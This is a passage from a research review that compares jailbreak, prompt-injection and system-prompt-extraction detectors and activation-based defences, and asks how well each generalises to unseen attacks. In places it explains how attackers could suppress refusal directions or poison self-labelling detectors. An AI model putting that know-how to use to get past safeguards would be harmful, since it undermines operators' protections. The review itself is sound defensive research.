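Developers often install a ready-made filter instead of training their own. Fomin tested several on the same data, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the larger Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B instructed to judge whether each prompt is safe. For each filter, the table shows the share of attacks it detected and the share the leave-one-dataset-out probe detected at the same false positive rate. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 cannot process the tool descriptions in InjecAgent.

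| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Injections in tool output | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | n/a | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | n/a | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
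| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

Each filter is good at what its developers built it for. Llama Guard catches nearly all plain harmful requests but few injections. The probe catches more kinds of attack at false-positive rates of 3% or 4.4%, but at 0.4% it catches fewer jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction attempts than Prompt Guard. Fomin writes in the summary that the probe beats all three on indirect injections, but this is not true at the 0.4% rate.

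Only the probe is known to have been tested on datasets absent from its training. Fomin used the other filters as released and did not control their training data, which may have included some of these public prompts. The probe had its own advantage, because Fomin set its thresholds using harmless prompts from the test.

Two other text classifiers were built specifically to detect prompt injections. ProtectAI's classifier caught only 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught more than 99.9% of the injections but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

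The model acting as judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four sets of instructions it received. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A developer who compared a new detector with the judge under only one set of instructions could make the judge look much weaker or much stronger than it would under another.

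### A near-perfect result on absent attack families

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports a 99.98% detection rate for its detector, AdvGuard. That rate may differ from these results because AdvGuard detects something different from Fomin's probe and was tested on material more similar to its training data.

AdvGuard considers a user's whole session. It works in four stages:

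1. A text classifier scores each query alone and blocks obvious attempts to extract the system prompt.
2. AdvGuard compares each remaining query with the earlier ones and links it to the most similar, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request creates a growing group of linked queries.
3. Once a group contains 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
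4. A small neural network classifies the suspicious groups, using only the strength and arrangement of the links.

The researchers tested the network in the last stage on about 2,000 groups for each absent family, half of them attacks. It detected every attack group from three of the families and 99.90% from the fourth, missing about one in 4,000 across all four. It raised no false alarms.

Each attack family has its own published code and prompts, so the held-out attacks came from a new source. The families also differ in technique. One rewords requests, one optimises them, one uses a trained agent, and one mutates existing prompts at random. But all four send many related queries to try to extract the operator's hidden instructions. The network doesn't receive the text of those queries, so a change of wording matters only if it changes the pattern of links. The patterns it learned from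 three families were probably also present in the fourth.

The harmless examples were less novel, because the training (70%), validation (20%) and test (10%) prompts all came from one pool. No prompt appeared in more than one part, but the paper does not name the datasets in the pool. The absence of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that they would be rare on unfamiliar harmless traffic. When the researchers mixed all four attack families into real conversations from the WildChat collection, the complete system flagged 3.40% of harmless queries.

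Fomin's result on Mosscap, which also consists of attempts to extract hidden text, is the closest comparison. Detection fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when Mosscap was left out of training. No other dataset devoted to extraction remained, so both the aim and the source of the attacks were unfamiliar to the probe. AdvGuard was always trained on three other attack families with the same aim as the held-out one. The probe also had to classify each prompt on its own, whereas AdvGuard's network could use dozens of queries.

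Both results can therefore be correct. Detection can carry over almost perfectly to a new attack method when the aim, the pattern of behaviour and the harmless traffic stay the same, but it can drop sharply when several of these change at once. A developer with a narrow task, such as protecting a system prompt, has more reason to expect detection to carry over than one who wants a single filter for every kind of attack.

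The detection rate of AdvGuard's own text classifier varied with the test data, even within a narrow task. The classifier caught at least 95% of extraction prompts in each of five tests that paired one attack collection with one harmless collection, but only 69% in tests with ordinary multi-turn conversations. An attacker who succeeds within a few queries only has to get past this classifier, because AdvGuard's network needs a longer history.

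### A detector built without jailbreaks

One way to keep a detector from overfitting to the attacks in its training data is to train it without any attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* does this with its detector, MTK.

MTK's reference bank contains 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten closest harmless prompts. If these ten are the closest prompts overall, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. Each harmful prompt that ranks ahead of any of these ten raises the average.

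For example, if the calculation used three neighbours instead of ten, and the closest harmless prompts were in positions 1, 4 and 6, the average would be 3.67. With no harmful prompts among them, they would be in positions 1, 2 and 3, and the average would be 2. Repeating this at every layer gives a list of averages, which the developers call a trajectory.

MTK is based on the expectation that a harmless prompt will stay near other harmless prompts through all the model's layers. A jailbreak may start near harmful prompts, because it contains a harmful request, and move towards harmless ones in later layers as the disguise takes effect. MTK fits an isolation forest to the trajectories of harmless prompts. The forest repeatedly divides the data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few divisions separate it from the rest.

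MTK's average AUC over ten attacks was between 0.923 and 0.953 on each of four models. It had a higher AUC than all seven other detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack. Detection was much weaker at low false positive rates. MTK caught 93% of GCG's optimised suffixes at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

The test and the reference bank both draw on AdvBench, although the developers say that the two come from different datasets and that this rules out leakage. The bank includes 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, and the developers built the test jailbreaks from AdvBench requests, so some jailbreaks may disguise a request already in the bank. This overlap probably did not produce the result, because in a separate experiment banks whose harmful prompts all came from AdvBench had AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894, while banks with none from AdvBench reached 0.929. Still,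 the test is better evidence that new methods can be detected than that new requests can.

### The same kind of detector on realistic traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues, whose retest found that MTK failed on one suffix attack, also tested four other detectors on the same twelve attack families. One was a simple probe trained on MTK's reference bank, which included harmful requests but no jailbreaks. The others were GradSafe, which compares the gradients that prompts produce; HiddenDetect, which checks the activations for signs of refusal; and a filter that flags text the model predicts poorly.

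Other detectors shared MTK's problem of false alarms on real users' prompts. The team set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to real conversations from WildChat. There, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%, and the probe flagged between 15.2% and 25.6%.

Some of the harmless prompts in the reference bank also came from Dolly. Dolly's prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. The harmless prompts in a test can therefore make a detector look better than it is, just as the attacks can, even when no prompt appears in both training and test.

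Correcting the threshold with real users' prompts brought the false positive rate close to the target but reduced detection. The probe's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna-7B. The next table gives results after this correction, with thresholds aimed at false positive rates of 5% and 1%.

| Model | MTK: AUC | MTK: detected at 5% | MTK: at 1% | Probe: AUC | Probe: detected at 5% | Probe: at 1% |
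|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the simple probe on Llama-3 caught 41.6% of attacks on average, the best result for any detector that used the model's internals. MTK has a higher AUC on that model but caught less than half as many attacks. MTK did better on Vicuna, but with a false positive rate of 2.0%, twice the target. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would already get 10,000 false alarms at 1%, so most operators would have little room to loosen the threshold.

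MTK's results also depended on which prompts were in the bank. On Mistral, the team drew new banks from the same sources while keeping the test prompts and the isolation forest's random settings fixed. Detection of SAA, the suffix attack that MTK had missed on Llama-3, ranged from 0% to 100% across these banks. Across about 50 full runs with different random seeds, the seed in the released code gave the best average AUC on three models and the second best on the fourth. A typical run would therefore have looked worse than the published one, though the team draws no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds.

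On Llama-2, part of MTK's ability to rank SAA correctly came from three faulty entries in the bank, which were leftover formatting from one of the source datasets. Banks with more of these entries had higher AUCs for SAA, and replacing the entries with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUC. Although MTK's training data contained no jailbreaks, its performance on SAA still depended partly on accidental features of that data.

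The published SAA prompts nearly all repeat one harmful request, so the detection rates for SAA could have been too high or too low. The team's replacement set of 850 different requests gave similar rates on the other models too, such as 11.2% instead of 11.4% on Llama-2 and 99.9% instead of 100% on Mistral, so the original figures were about right. The new set also showed that the suffix does not explain every miss. Without the suffix, MTK caught 93.5% on Llama-2 but only 6.7% on Vicuna, where the template around the request was apparently enough to hide it.

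The filter for unpredictable text caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% target. Suffixes of this kind look like gibberish, so the filter can detect them without assessing whether the prompt is harmful. It detected fluent attacks poorly, and its average detection rate over all twelve families at the 5% target was between 12.1% and 25.2%. An operator could run it alongside a probe to catch attacks that the probe misses, but would have to accept the false alarms of both.

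## Whether a shared internal mechanism predicts protection

An attack's type is a poor guide to whether a detector trained on other attacks will catch it, but the model's activations might be a better one. If different attacks work by causing the same internal change, a defence that blocks this change should also stop future attacks. Representation Rerouting, the training method behind circuit breakers, applies a similar idea to harmful answers. There is fairly good evidence that attacks share part of their mechanism, but nobody seems to have shown that how much they share predicts how well a defence will work.

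### One refusal direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at every layer and at several positions in the prompt. They then chose the difference that best controlled refusal on a validation set as the model's "refusal direction".

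To remove the direction, they changed the activations at every layer. If x is the list of activations and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), then r · x is 3 and x′ is (0, 4), so the part along r is gone and the rest is unchanged. With this direction removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

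The direction controlled refusal better in some models than in others. After an equivalent change to the weights, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of HarmBench's requests. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so Llama could apparently still refuse in some other way.

Jailbreak prompts may not prevent refusal in the same way as removing a direction from the activations. The study's direct evidence comes from one optimised suffix and one small model, Qwen 1.8B. With the suffix attached, 128 harmful requests produced about as little activity along the refusal direction as harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length had little effect. With the optimised suffix, the attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction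 could represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

Later work found more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that still control refusal when mixed in any positive proportions.

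Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because each layer of a model recombines the activations from the layer before. Removing one direction weakened the other in later layers. The team therefore looked for directions that stay unchanged at every layer when another is removed, and still found several. On Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of these together led the model to give more harmful answers than removing the original direction.

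An attacker can also suppress these other directions through text. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, which succeeded on 36% of requests. A defence that protected only the best-known direction might miss such an attack.

Refusals may nevertheless share some features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but traces them to a shared core of features plus others specific to each kind. Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing although its activations still marked the request as harmful.

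### Jailbreak vectors that work across attack types

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared the attacks themselves. They applied 25 types of attack to 352 harmful requests and tested four open models, all of which are now old. For each attack type that worked well on a model, they calculated a jailbreak vector:

v = average over requests of (activations with the attack − activations without it)

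The activations come from the end of the prompt at the model's middle layer. Any two vectors from the same model had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Attacks that ask for an encyclopedia article were slightly less similar to the rest.

The team then used the vectors as a defence. For each attack type, they took 20 successful prompts that they had not used to compute that type's vector, and reran them while subtracting one vector from the activations at every position. Attack success without steering was 100% because they had selected only prompts that succeeded.

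The table shows average success across all the attack types used with each model. The third column gives the range across the vectors of effective attacks. The fourth column, calculated from the published results for each attack type, gives the result for a vector made by translating requests into Italian. The last column gives the result for a random vector of the same length.

| Model | Attack types used | Effective attacks' vectors | Italian vector | Random vector |
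|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 0% to 13.1% | 36.2% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13 | 0% to 13.9% | 15.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 12 | 0% to 0.4% | 4.2% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 14 | 0% to 10.7% | Not reported | 71.4% |

Subtracting a single attack type's vector cut average attack success to between 0% and 14%, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector. The vector for optimised suffixes cut success to zero on all three models for which the team built one, even though most of the other attacks, unlike these suffixes, are readable. Adding an attack type's vector to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

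These averages include each vector's results against its own attack type, and they hide some failures. In the worst pairing, on MPT, 55% of the attacks still succeeded. The test also used only harmful prompts, so it did not measure how often the same subtraction would make a model refuse harmless requests.

The Italian vector worked much better than a random vector on all three models, and nearly as well as the other vectors on Qwen. Yet translation into Italian was a weak attack, succeeding on only 0.9% to 12.2% of requests to these models. This complicates the interpretation, because a vector from such a weak attack should have done little if the vectors stopped attacks only by removing whatever makes a jailbreak succeed.

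Ball and colleagues suggest that the shared mechanism may be a weakening of the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Most successful attacks did reduce this signal, but the size of the reduction did not predict how often an attack succeeded. One role-play attack succeeded on 96.9% of requests to Qwen with a comparatively small reduction, and reductions on MPT were generally small. Weakening this signal may therefore be only one of several ways to jailbreak a model.

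### Probes that fail on a new method

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In a 2025 revision, the researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five open models to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

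The probes were more than 80% accurate on new examples of known methods for three models, and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The team then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. More flexible probes had the same problem as simple linear ones.

Mistral's model was an exception, with consistently better results on held-out methods. Kirch and colleagues note that it had no explicit safety training. It was also the easiest to jailbreak, so its probes had more successful attempts to learn from. On Llama-3.2-3B, even the most effective method worked 14% of the time, or on about 42 of the 300 requests. With so few successes, some of the variation between held-out methods may be chance.

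In the same study, using the probes to steer the models made them refuse more of the harmful requests. But those requests contained no jailbreaks, so the result does not show that steering protects against a jailbreak method absent from the training data. The researchers also acknowledge that attacks may share features their probes could not detect.

### How both results can hold

A small example shows how attacks can share a mechanism that a detector fails to use. Let a plain harmful request have activations (0, 0, 0), and let two attacks change them by:

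v₁ = s + d₁ = (1, 1, 0)

v₂ = s + d₂ = (1, 0, 1)

The shared part, s, is (1, 0, 0), and the attack-specific parts, d₁ and d₂, are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). All three have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. Adding s to each attack-specific part gives v₁ = (1, 1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues measured.

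Subtracting v₁ from a prompt that uses the second attack leaves v₂ − v₁ = (0, −1, 1), which no longer contains the shared part, s. The model will refuse again if the attack worked through s, but the attack may still succeed if it worked through d₂.

Training a detector only on the first attack doesn't favour s over d₁, because either one separates that attack from plain requests perfectly. If the detector relies on d₁ alone, it scores the second attack 0 and misses it. Even if it weights s and d₁ equally, it scores the first attack 2 and the second 1, so a threshold halfway between 0 and 2 puts the second attack exactly on the boundary.

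Training on more attacks of this form should help. With nine attacks, a linear detector that separates them from plain requests by the widest possible margin gives the shared part, s, nine times as much weight as each specific part. A known attack then scores 10 and a new one 9, both above the threshold of 5. Real data are messier, partly because detectors may learn shortcuts from the datasets. But Kirch and colleagues trained on nine methods and tested on a tenth, so by this reasoning their probes should have done better if a large shared part had distinguished successful attacks from failed ones.

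However, Ball and colleagues compare attacked prompts with plain ones, whereas Kirch and colleagues compare successful attacks with unsuccessful ones. If every attacked prompt contains s whether or not the attack works, s cannot help a probe predict success, but removing it could still make the model refuse. The probes' poor results on attack methods absent from their training are therefore evidence against a common signal of success, but not against a common change that a defence could block.

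The method of Ball and colleagues also tends to make the vectors similar. Each vector is the average for an attack minus the average for plain requests, which is essentially the same for every attack type. Suppose the averages for the two attacks and for the plain requests are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vectors are then (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine is again 0.5. The attacks lead to completely different states, so the similarity comes only from subtracting the same average.

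A defence may still benefit from the vectors' shared starting point. The model usually refuses plain harmful requests, so subtracting a vector pushes the activations back towards a state in which the model refuses. This would also explain why the Italian vector worked, since it has the same starting point as the others. But the cosines alone cannot show that the attacks lead to the same end state.

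Other work fits the idea that attacks push a model's activations out of a common region in different ways. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, examined 32,507 prompts on Vicuna-7B, including jailbreaks made by seven methods. They describe plain harmful requests as lying inside a "safety boundary" that jailbreaks cross. The model refused over 99% of harmful requests when its activations were unaltered, but it refused fewer the further the team pushed them in random directions, so no particular direction was needed to reduce refusals.

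They also argue that earlier studies disagreed about how jailbreaks work because those studies used too few prompts, typically about 100. Some patterns that looked clear in small samples disappeared in larger ones. Their defence pulls unusually large or small activations back towards the average, and they report that it stops over 98% of attacks on average. It doesn't require attacks to share a common direction, but the team chose its layers and settings by how well they stopped attacks. The results therefore test the defence on unseen attacks only when the attack method was left out of that tuning.

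*TERM* (2026) plots Llama-3.1-8B's activations and likewise finds jailbreak families spread over several regions that overlap with harmless prompts. It treats these plots as qualitative, and two-dimensional plots can hide a separation that exists in the full activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

### A common direction in models that read images

The most extensive recent evidence for a common direction comes from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Adding an image to a harmful request can make such a model comply. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated a jailbreak direction from 100 harmful requests in a single dataset, HADES. A model had answered 50 of these requests and refused the other 50.

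Their defence runs each request with and without the image and measures how much of the change caused by the image lies along this direction. If that share exceeds a threshold, the defence subtracts only that part of the change. The table shows attack success rates on one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the category row, each of five kinds of harm has its own direction, which is tested on the other four.

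| What was new in the test | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the same dataset | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| Dataset: MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| Dataset: RedTeam2K | 49.8% | 21.9% |
| Category of harm | 76.7% to 92.0% | 3.8% to 25.4% |
| Attack method (five methods) | 63.7% to 85.2% | 9.0% to 14.9% |

The direction was also stable across datasets and types of image, with a cosine above 0.7 between every pair of directions calculated from them. Subtracting a random direction instead of the jailbreak direction left attack success almost unchanged, at 84.2% on HADES. Adding the jailbreak direction to refused requests turned 67.7% to 80.1% of them into jailbreaks, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

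The tests of whether the direction stays the same hold out datasets and categories of harm, not attack methods. They show that the direction does not depend much on what the attacker asks for. The five attack methods in the last row did not contribute to the direction, so that row is closer to a test on new attacks. But three of the five are variants of one technique for transforming images, and all five use requests from HADES, the dataset that supplied the direction. The defence does not cover text-only jailbreaks.

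Wei and colleagues also tried an attack designed to avoid triggering the defence. It succeeded on at most 14% of 100 requests, compared with 12% for an attack designed without knowledge of the defence. This result is encouraging but covers only one kind of attack, which optimises a single image patch for all 100 requests.

### Transfer between models

Researchers also use "transfer" to mean that a jailbreak written for one model works on another. This is different from whether training a model against one attack protects that same model against a new one. Even if a jailbreak works on every model, defenders may learn nothing from that about the next jailbreak.

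Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations. The similarity score is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one.

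The researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The predictions were never poor for highly similar models, but they were also good for some dissimilar ones. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more similar and helped jailbreaks carry over, so similarity seems to be part of the reason jailbreaks transfer.

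Whether an attack on one model works on another also depends on whether it changes the prompt or the model's internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on representations generally fail on other models unless the models arrange their activations in similar ways. For example, two models might use the same two activations but store them in opposite order, so that the first reads its answer from position one and the second from position two. Any change to the prompt affects both answers equally, but adding 1 to position one changes only the first model's answer. For the same reason, a developer cannot assume that a steering vector made for one model will protect another.

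*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) examines when defences carry over between models. It reports that defences optimised for a few representative models provide most of the benefit of optimising a separate defence for every model. This could save developers a good deal of work, but the paper does not show whether any of those defences would stop a new kind of attack.

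### What a test of prediction requires

To find out whether internal similarity predicts protection, researchers would have to measure the similarity first and the protection afterwards, on attack families that played no part in choosing the measure. One way to do this has five steps:

1. Use one group of attack families to choose the measure, including the layer, the position in the prompt and the formula.
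2. Take a second group of families and measure how similar each is to the defence's training attacks, using the undefended model.
3. Write down which families the defence should protect against best.
4. Build the defence without any attacks from the second group.
5. Attack the defended model with each of those families and compare the results with the prediction.

Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless prompts, which kept the measurement separate from the jailbreaks. But they chose to read the activations four-fifths of the way through each model because that layer best predicted transfer. The same measure may therefore predict transfer somewhat less well on new models and attacks.

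The last step should account for how well each attack worked without the defence. If a defence cuts one family's success rate from 80% to 20% and another's from 10% to 5%, the first has had the larger reduction (75% compared with 50%), even though its final rate is higher. Researchers would also need to hold the refusal rate for harmless requests constant, because a model that refuses everything is protected against every family.

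Many studies of internal mechanisms cannot test whether a shared mechanism predicts protection, because their training and test attacks are too alike. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a detector on internal signs of jailbreaks and tests it on 100 other jailbreaks. Both sets come from the same collection of jailbreaks found online, and neither contains optimised attacks.

A brief search found no study that carries out the whole test for attacks. Ball and colleagues come close, since they report both the similarity of their vectors and the effect of each vector on each attack type. Encyclopedia-style attacks were less similar to the others, and a vector from one of them was the least protective on Vicuna 13B, which suggests that similarity and protection are linked. But this pattern was found in existing results rather than predicted in advance. On Qwen, nearly every vector stopped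 nearly every attack, so there was almost no variation to predict.

Wei and colleagues measured how far several attack methods move the activations along their jailbreak direction, and separately how well the defence stopped each method. They did not report whether the defence worked best against the methods that moved the activations furthest. Such a comparison would cover only five methods, three of which are variants of one technique. That leaves three independent families, and a measure unrelated to protection would rank them correctly by chance one time in six, however many prompts each family contained.

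Even a measure that passed this test might fail once attackers responded to the defence. If the defence blocks the change that most attacks share, the attacks that still succeed will tend to work in some other way. Wollschläger and colleagues aimed suffixes at a second refusal direction, which suggests that attackers with access to a model's weights could search for such attacks deliberately.

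## Attacks recorded over time and open red-team exercises

Most of the tests described so far use held-out attacks as a stand-in for attacks that do not exist yet. Dated records of jailbreaks allow a closer test, because researchers can train a detector on one month's attacks and test it on those that spread later. Open red-team exercises are a harder test for a defence, since people try to invent attacks on the finished system and earn money if they succeed.

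### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real conversations from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The team simulated the other 3,000 using 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreak templates. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, as a novice might, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. The team then added a different harmful request to nearly every jailbreak.

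Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, was fine-tuned to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data and then left unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

That is a slow decline, but the average may understate the decline on new templates. With 3,000 draws from 76 templates, each template appears about 40 times on average, and one that was popular in spring could reappear in autumn with a new request. The miss rate for templates that first appeared late in the year could therefore be well above 5.5%. The team also dated each template from the day it gained the most votes, so the dates show when attacks became popular, which may be some time after their invention.

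### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues then tried to keep the detector up to date without paying people to label new prompts:

1. Train the detector on a month of prompts that people have labelled.
2. Each week, use the current detector to label every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
3. Add these prompts to the training data, treating the labels as correct.
4. Train a new detector on all the data and use it for the following week.

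The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period at two false positive rates.

| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones. The improvement at the 0.1% false positive rate is larger than the two-point margin of error in the fixed detector's figures. Either false positive rate could change in real use, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with other detectors.

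Suppose the detector flags anything that scores above 0.5. A slightly altered jailbreak scores 0.8, so the detector labels it an attack and is retrained on that label. The next alteration would have scored 0.4 with the old detector but scores 0.7 with the retrained one, so it is also labelled correctly and used for training. A completely new kind of attack might score only 0.1. The detector would label it harmless, and retraining on that label would teach the next detector the same mistake.

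Self-labelling worked less well when the detector started with few human labels or went a long time between updates. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, a detector that started with only a week of human labels and retrained weekly on its own labels missed 2.7% of jailbreaks. One that retrained every two months missed 4.5%, the same as a detector that never retrained. Retraining on human labels kept misses at 0.4% or below in every case. Model size also mattered. At a 1% false positive rate, a model about a third as large missed 6.5% without retraining, 5.4% when retrained on its own labels and 0.3% when retrained on human labels.

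Frequent updates matter in other areas of security too. *DRIFT* (2026) finds that detectors for web domains generated by malware degrade rapidly within a year or two of training, so yearly retraining helps only briefly.

The team tested a sudden change in attack type using GCG's optimised suffixes and AutoDAN, neither of which appears in the dataset. Among the attacks that obtained a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

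### Active monitoring

To find attacks of this kind, Piet and colleagues propose active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does to a model instead of how it is worded:

1. Check whether the model's answer was harmful, and ignore the prompt if not.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful request from the text around it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests into that text, one at a time, and send each result to a test model.
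4. Flag the original prompt if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm.

The last step requires different kinds of harm because some long prompts produce the same harmful answer whatever request they contain. Active monitoring is designed to find reusable jailbreaks, and these prompts are not reusable.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that obtained harmful answers, and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector did better on this dataset, missing 0.2% at the same false positive rate. Active monitoring did better on the unfamiliar attacks, catching 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks.

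Active monitoring needs the model's answer, so it is better suited to discovering new jailbreaks than to blocking them. Because its false positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining, Piet and colleagues suggest having human analysts review what it flags and add confirmed examples to the detector's training data.

All these results come from 2023, when most jailbreaks in circulation were hand-written templates. The dataset covers only reusable, single-turn attacks, and the team assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who did know could look for prompts that the detector would label harmless, and each of those prompts would enter its training data with the wrong label.

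### Rapid response to new attacks

Another approach is to accept that some new attacks will succeed at first and to train on them as soon as possible. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed this because attackers had publicly broken strong defences, including circuit breakers, within hours of release. Their results are now history, but some later systems follow much the same procedure:

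1. Find a successful jailbreak, for example by reviewing answers after users have received them.
2. Have a language model write many similar attacks for other harmful requests, a step the paper calls proliferation.
3. Fine-tune an input classifier on these attacks and on harmless prompts.
4. Adjust the threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

The team tested six attack strategies, including PAIR, Crescendo (a multi-turn attack) and requests written in cipher. They also made a variant of each strategy, such as a different cipher, and kept it out of the classifier's training data. After the classifier had trained on one observed example of each strategy, plus about 1,000 generated ones, average attack success was 99.6% lower for the observed forms and 93.6% lower for the unseen variants. Much of the reduction came from proliferation, the step that generated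 the extra examples. Average success across both groups was 12% without it and about 1.3% with it.

The unseen variants are close relatives of the observed attacks, so the test doesn't show how the defence would handle a seventh strategy. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can cause great damage. It should work better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or is likely to try out a jailbreak on something minor first. They also warn that attackers who know how the system updates might design attacks around it.

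### Retraining since 2024

More recent work automates parts of this process. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) flags prompts whose internal representations are far from those of both familiar safe prompts and familiar unsafe ones, then trains the guard on them. The guard reached its best protection against a new attack after a median of two update steps. *DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a guard against an automated attacker that keeps evolving, and reports that the guard catches an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks.

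The most direct evidence from real use comes from Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, by Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), several of whom work or have worked at Sangfor, describes a guard that the company has been updating in production since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, and the system keeps mainly those that the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In about two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a less common language, and staff took over after two failed attempts.

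The published scores also show how much each update helped against threats that arrived later. The table lists six of the 15 threats in the order Sangfor trained on them. It gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Threat | Original guard | After training on earlier threats | After training on this threat |
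|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | No earlier threats | 96.65 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 |
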